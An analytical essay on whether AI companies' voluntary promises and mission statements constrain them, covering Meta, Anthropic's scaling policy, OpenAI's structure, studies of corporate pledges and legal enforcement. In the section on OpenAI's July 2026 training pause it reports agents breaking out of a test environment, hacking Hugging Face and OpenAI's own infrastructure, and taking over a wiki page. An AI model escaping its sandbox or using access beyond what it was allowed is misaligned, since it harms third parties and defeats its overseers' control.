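The letter did not strictly rule out what Meta had been considering. It concerns what Meta will offer its users, and Meta could give every one of them a personal agent while employing very few people itself. Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay for Meta keeps the vision but makes room for this possibility by predicting that companies may shrink while their number grows.

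More than 1,800 Meta employees signed a petition against the keystroke programme, worried about their jobs and about the security of their passwords, immigration papers and card details. In June Meta let them switch the tracking off for up to 30 minutes at a time. *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that an engineer then discovered that people across the company could see the data, including private conversations. *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (Stan, 2026) says Meta suspended the programme in June. In September it was still suspended but not cancelled, and Meta said that taking part would be optional if it returned. The staff protest and the data leak explain these changes without reference to Meta's stated vision.

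The August essay also makes two promises that outsiders can check more easily. It says that Meta's board will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them, and that Meta will "soon" resume releasing some open-source models. It is too early to judge whether Meta has kept either promise. The one about the board is much firmer than anything in the 2025 letter because it specifies who will act and what they will do. But the essay acknowledges that Meta is a founder-controlled company, so directors who refused to approve a release would be opposing the shareholder whose votes elect them.

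### OpenAI and Thinking Machines since the summer

Outsiders can check little of what OpenAI's June sentence says about automation, and there is no public sign that the company has since withheld an agent or feature because it would automate too much. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra around the start of September and announced that it had its automated research intern. Kahn describes the next step, the automated researcher, as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision.

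Pachocki wrote in September that the challenge is to automate research in a way that "keeps people a part of the continued improvement process". This might be a standard worth holding OpenAI to. OpenAI could report what share of the improvements in each new model a person proposed, tested or approved. Without some such figure, the standard is so loose that one researcher reading a weekly summary would meet it.

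Thinking Machines has spent some money on its July vision, through research grants for interactivity. Its other releases since then are consistent with either automation or augmentation, and its November model improved most at working alone. The clearest test will be whether the company releases its interactive system widely during 2026, as planned. Even if it does, that would be weak evidence that the vision constrained it, because interactivity distinguishes Thinking Machines from its competitors and the company would have commercial reasons to pursue it anyway.

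### Three promises with a longer record

AI developers' statements about automation are recent. Some of their older promises, on other subjects, were made long enough ago that circumstances have since changed.

| Company | Earlier text | Later text | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | June 2018: will not pursue weapons, or other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people | February 2025: no list of excluded uses; promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights | Global competition, in which democracies should lead |
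| Anthropic | September 2023: will pause if it cannot put the required safeguards in place | February 2026: safety goals that are "nonbinding but publicly-declared" | Unclear thresholds, slow governments, and safeguards that one company may be unable to achieve alone |
| OpenAI | Tax return for 2023: AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | Tax return for 2024: ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" | None in the return; OpenAI explained its change of structure by its need for capital |

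Google made its pledge after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published *AI at Google* (2018), which listed uses of AI that the company would not pursue. That October, Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked certifications for parts of the work.

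Amazon and Microsoft had made no such pledge and stayed in the competition. Comparing them with Google can reveal whether the pledge was a constraint, but Google was also well behind both companies in cloud computing and might have lost anyway. The withdrawal probably belongs under "kept at a cost", though Google may have given up no more than a bid.

Google's pledge not to build certain things lasted six years and eight months. In *Responsible AI* (2025), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and James Manyika, Autor's co-author on collaborative AI, announced new principles that left out the list of those things. Journalists noticed the omission at once because the old list had been specific. OpenAI, by contrast, could abandon the idea behind its June sentence without changing the wording.

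### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the most demanding voluntary promise any frontier developer had made. The first version, in September 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Its central clause, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* summarises it, committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

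From March 2025, one threshold in the policy called for stronger safeguards once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. No developer has come closer to a checkable commitment about automated research, though the policy didn't limit how much research Anthropic could automate and only called for proof of safety first. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised when it launched the previous model.

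Anthropic says the policy changed what it did. To meet the policy's standard for models that might help someone make chemical or biological weapons, it built classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, and it turned them on in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) calls the cost "reasonable". It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that some competitors deployed similar classifiers. These similarities may mean that the policy influenced other companies too, or that Anthropic would have built the classifiers without it.

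Anthropic also made smaller adjustments. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. On 14 May 2025, in the same month that it activated the new safeguards, it amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it narrowed the standard just before the company had to meet it.

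Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed the pause. Firstpost reports that Anthropic told Business Insider it would no longer abide by its commitment to pause scaling or delay new models, and cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic's longer explanation is that test results were ambiguous. Models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not argue that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies did not prove that it was high. One company might also be unable to implement some of the safeguards for later levels. For instance, meeting the strictest security standard in a report by the research organisation RAND would probably require help from national security agencies.

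Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the main change as Anthropic no longer promising to withhold a potentially unsafe model if somebody else has already released one.

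People disagree about how much Anthropic had originally promised. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the person who led the policy's rewrite says the old version made it easy to think Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A critic commenting on the same post on LessWrong answers that the text had been unconditional, and that Anthropic could have written a conditional promise if it had meant one. The critic's argument is stronger, because a reader in 2023 had no reason to think the pause depended on what competitors did.

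Anthropic therefore kept its promise while that was relatively easy, and dropped the most demanding part before it had to act on it. It did build safeguards in the meantime, and a developer that had promised nothing might not have built them as early. But a promise to stop matters most when stopping would hurt the company, which is also when the company has the most reason to change the promise. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, as any company is.

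Some of the measures that replaced the pause are easier to check. Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals and grades its own progress, and by April it had reported reaching two of them. It has also given its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. The trust helps choose the company's directors and has no financial stake in the company.

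### OpenAI's mission and structure

The change in OpenAI's tax returns attracted attention because it removed the word "safely", as Alnoor Ebrahim pointed out in The Conversation in 2026. That removal is weaker evidence of a change of aim than it appears, because the new wording is close to that of the 2018 Charter, and Altman and Pachocki repeated it in June beside a paragraph about safety and human control. The deletion of "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" matters more, because a company that raises tens of billions of dollars from investors can hardly describe itself that way.

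OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a commercial arm and limited what investors could earn, to 100 times their money in the first round. In December 2024 it proposed letting the commercial company run its own operations without the nonprofit's control, writing that investors needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, OpenAI dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control. The reorganisation it completed that October removed the limit on investors' returns but left the nonprofit with the power to appoint the company's directors and about 26 per cent of the shares.

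OpenAI's change of plan is the closest thing to proof of constraint in the record, because the company had already published what it originally intended to do. The mission statement needed legal backing to have this effect. OpenAI had placed its assets in a charity, and officials could go to court to keep those assets serving the charity's purpose. The protection is still limited, because the boards of the nonprofit and the company have mostly the same members.

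### The training pause of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) and several other news reports cover OpenAI's response, and OpenAI itself has published an unusual amount of detail.

On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service in which models run code during training. It restored the service with tighter restrictions and paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new security standards caused "great cost and delays". Monitoring alone adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing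 needed to run the monitored models. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August.

On 7 August, OpenAI imposed a separate restriction, confining work on Astra to its most secure environments because early tests suggested that the model might reach the "critical" level for hacking in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model because of fears about hacking.

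In the week after 7 August, the computing power that OpenAI devoted to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent. The amount for other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the fall. OpenAI did not publish the totals, but the percentages imply them. If *a* is the computing that Astra used beforehand and *b* is what the other models used, then

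0.172 × *b* = 0.85 × 0.592 × *a*

so *b* is about 2.9 times *a*. With the total set at 100, the week looked like this:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

A restriction that removed more than half of the training on one kind of model thus reduced the total by only about 2 per cent. OpenAI itself concludes that computing power remains valuable under new controls and will be put to other uses. Slowing AI development as a whole requires limiting the total, not just the work on a single model.

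These figures describe the August restriction. The July pause sharply reduced this kind of training, and for the rest of that period most of the computing used on Astra-class experiments went to testing the new safeguards.

OpenAI says that in July it acted on its commitment to slow or stop unsafe development. It certainly gave something up by doing so. It is less clear that the commitment was the reason, since a company whose own agents had broken into its research systems would want to shut them down even without such a commitment. The August restriction is better evidence that a commitment affected a decision, because OpenAI had defined the critical level before Astra existed and accepted the restrictions when the evidence that Astra might reach that level was only preliminary. However, the delay was short, as OpenAI released Astra within about a month.

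Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI will revise the framework. The revision could make it stricter, since the company says the existing version pays too little attention to training. But the framework would then have faced only one serious test before being changed. Outsiders also depend on OpenAI to tell them when the next test occurs. Kahn reports that OpenAI had failed to disclose another incident, in which a different group of its agents took over a page on a German wiki.

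None of this limited how much work AI does, and OpenAI has not yet given up anything to keep people employed or involved. But it has shown that it will give up computing power and time when its models become dangerous, which makes its statements about danger more credible than they were in June.

### Studies of voluntary promises

Individual cases are easy to pick selectively, so research that scores many companies by the same rules is helpful. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined sixteen companies that had agreed to eight commitments proposed by the Biden administration from July 2023 onwards. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and reporting what the models can and can't do. The study divided the commitments into specific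 indicators and gave companies credit for what they had publicly disclosed.

OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

A low score may reflect secrecy more than neglect, particularly on security, where a company has good reasons not to describe its defences. A high score doesn't show that the commitments changed what a company did, because OpenAI, for example, might have tested its models just as thoroughly if the White House had never asked. To find out, researchers would need to know what each company did before it signed and what similar companies did without signing. Even that comparison would be rough, because there are only sixteen signatories and most are very different.

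Research on corporate purpose has much larger samples. In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, published a statement in which 181 of them promised to serve customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. For *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), the legal scholars Bebchuk and Tallarita asked the companies who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that answered, 47 said the chief executive had signed without the board's approval. Boards normally vote on major changes of direction, so the executives apparently did not regard the statement as one.

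Their follow-up, *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, looked at what more than a hundred of the companies did over the next two years. Many updated their governance guidelines, but they generally added nothing that improved the position of employees or other groups, and most kept language that put shareholders first. Shareholders submitted over forty proposals asking companies how they were carrying out the statement, and most of the companies replied that joining it did not require them to change anything. Most companies also did not mention that they had signed in the proxy statements they send to shareholders before annual meetings.

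Those documents show what companies wrote about their governance, and a company could treat its workers better without rewriting its guidelines. In *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, Raghunandan and Rajgopal looked at behaviour instead, and found that the signatories had broken federal labour and environmental rules more often than other companies in the same industries. Signing may not have made companies behave worse, since those with poor records have more need of good publicity and so more reason to sign. Either way, signing the statement was a poor guide to which companies treated workers well.

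*The Value of Corporate Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2015) found that the values large companies advertised on their websites were unrelated to how well the companies performed, but that employees' views of whether their managers were honest were related to performance. A stated aim may therefore have some effect where staff believe that managers mean it. But at Meta in 2026, the share of favourable answers in the staff survey fell from 74 to 55 per cent while the company prepared to advertise that it was betting on people.

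Statements by AI developers could matter more than those by the Roundtable's members, because many of the developers' researchers chose their employer partly for its mission and could easily find another job. But the general record gives no reason to expect a broad statement to change conduct unless something else enforces it.

### What could bind a company

Whether a stated vision constrains a company's later decisions may depend partly on the company's legal form. SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (2026) identifies the business that carried out the July pause as OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. Anthropic has the same form. Delaware law requires directors of such a company to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its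 founding document. An ordinary company's directors can also consider workers, but usually only to serve shareholders in the long run.

The duty is easy to satisfy. A court will generally accept an informed decision by directors without a conflict of interest unless no sensible person would have approved it. Only shareholders, not workers or customers, can sue to enforce the balance, and in a private company they need at least 2 per cent of the shares, which would be worth $10 billion at a valuation of $500 billion. Once a company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough, so a listing would greatly increase the number of people able to sue. But they would still have to show that directors had neglected the public benefit. OpenAI's stated public benefit is that AGI should benefit all of humanity, and a director could honestly believe that full automation would achieve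 this.

Companies can also give up their status as public benefit corporations. CNBC reported in 2025 that Musk's xAI, which had begun as one in Nevada, had quietly done so by May 2024.

As part of its settlement with the attorneys general, OpenAI accepted a stricter rule. On questions of safety and security, its directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests. This rule could eventually affect decisions about automation if OpenAI's leaders think that automating everything would be dangerous. It would not help someone whose only objection was that full automation is unfulfilling.

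Buyers of shares can sue a company if its prospectus contains a false statement about something important, and the legal protection that listed companies usually have for forecasts doesn't apply to a first sale. A prospectus is therefore a better guide to a company's plans than an essay. SpaceX's prospectus described Macrohard as a way both to augment people and to run a company without them. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that an earlier version estimated SpaceX's possible market at up to $28.5 trillion, with more than 90 per cent of it from AI. That is many times what the world spends on software, so much of the money would presumably have to come from what employers now spend on people.

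Securities law does much less to enforce a vision. Courts usually treat general aspirations as "puffery", language too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. Goldman Sachs shareholders pursued a lawsuit for more than a decade over statements such as the bank's claim that its clients' interests always came first. In 2023 an appeals court ruled that they could not proceed as a class, partly because the statements were so generic. "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want" would be at least as hard to sue over, because it expresses a wish. Investors would have a much better case if OpenAI told them that a named researcher approved every large experiment and nobody did.

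Employees have constrained AI companies faster than courts have. Their protests contributed to Google's 2018 pledge and to Meta's concessions on keystroke tracking. But employees' power depends on how much the company needs them, so Brynjolfsson's argument about bargaining power applies inside AI companies too. About 2 per cent of Meta's workforce signed the petition, and the company cut more than four times that many jobs in May. If OpenAI succeeds in building an automated researcher, it will depend less on the employees best placed to object to how it uses one.

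Customers can make a developer's vague promise enforceable by writing it into a contract. A hospital could require that a diagnostic system never send a result to a patient before a doctor has reviewed it, and claim damages if it did. But the customers who pay most for AI are employers, and few of them would pay a developer to limit how much work its product can take over. A trade union could negotiate such a limit with the employer, but that agreement would not bind the developer.

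The law can bind a company regardless of its stated vision. Bosworth told American employees that they could not opt out of tracking on their work laptops, but Platformer notes that Meta could not use the software in Europe because of privacy law and worker protections.

Legislators have also begun to make voluntary promises binding. Since January 2026 California has required large frontier developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and to follow it. They can change the framework, but they have to publish the new version with their reasons. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Whether this is enough depends on a simple comparison. Leaving reputation aside, a company saves money by breaking a rule if

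cost of obeying > chance of a penalty × size of the penalty

If delaying a model for a month would cost a company $50 million in sales, a guaranteed fine of $1 million would not change its decision, though it may still want to avoid a public finding that it broke its own rules. The law covers catastrophic harm but not jobs or people's role in the work.

Rules that companies agree on together could be stronger than promises each makes alone, because no company would lose customers to a less careful rival. For this reason, Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and OpenAI's November proposal calls for shared limits. But competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less. The Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* reports that people who pay for chatbots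 sued the four companies in September 2026, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement.

The subscribers would have to prove that an agreement existed, and executives who separately say similar things have not necessarily made one. But the case gives company lawyers a reason to object to the most useful kind of statement, "we will stop at this point if our competitors do". Amodei has asked the American government for a narrow exemption so that companies can discuss safety, while Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one. Governments could avoid the problem by setting the limit themselves, because companies would not be colluding by obeying the same law.
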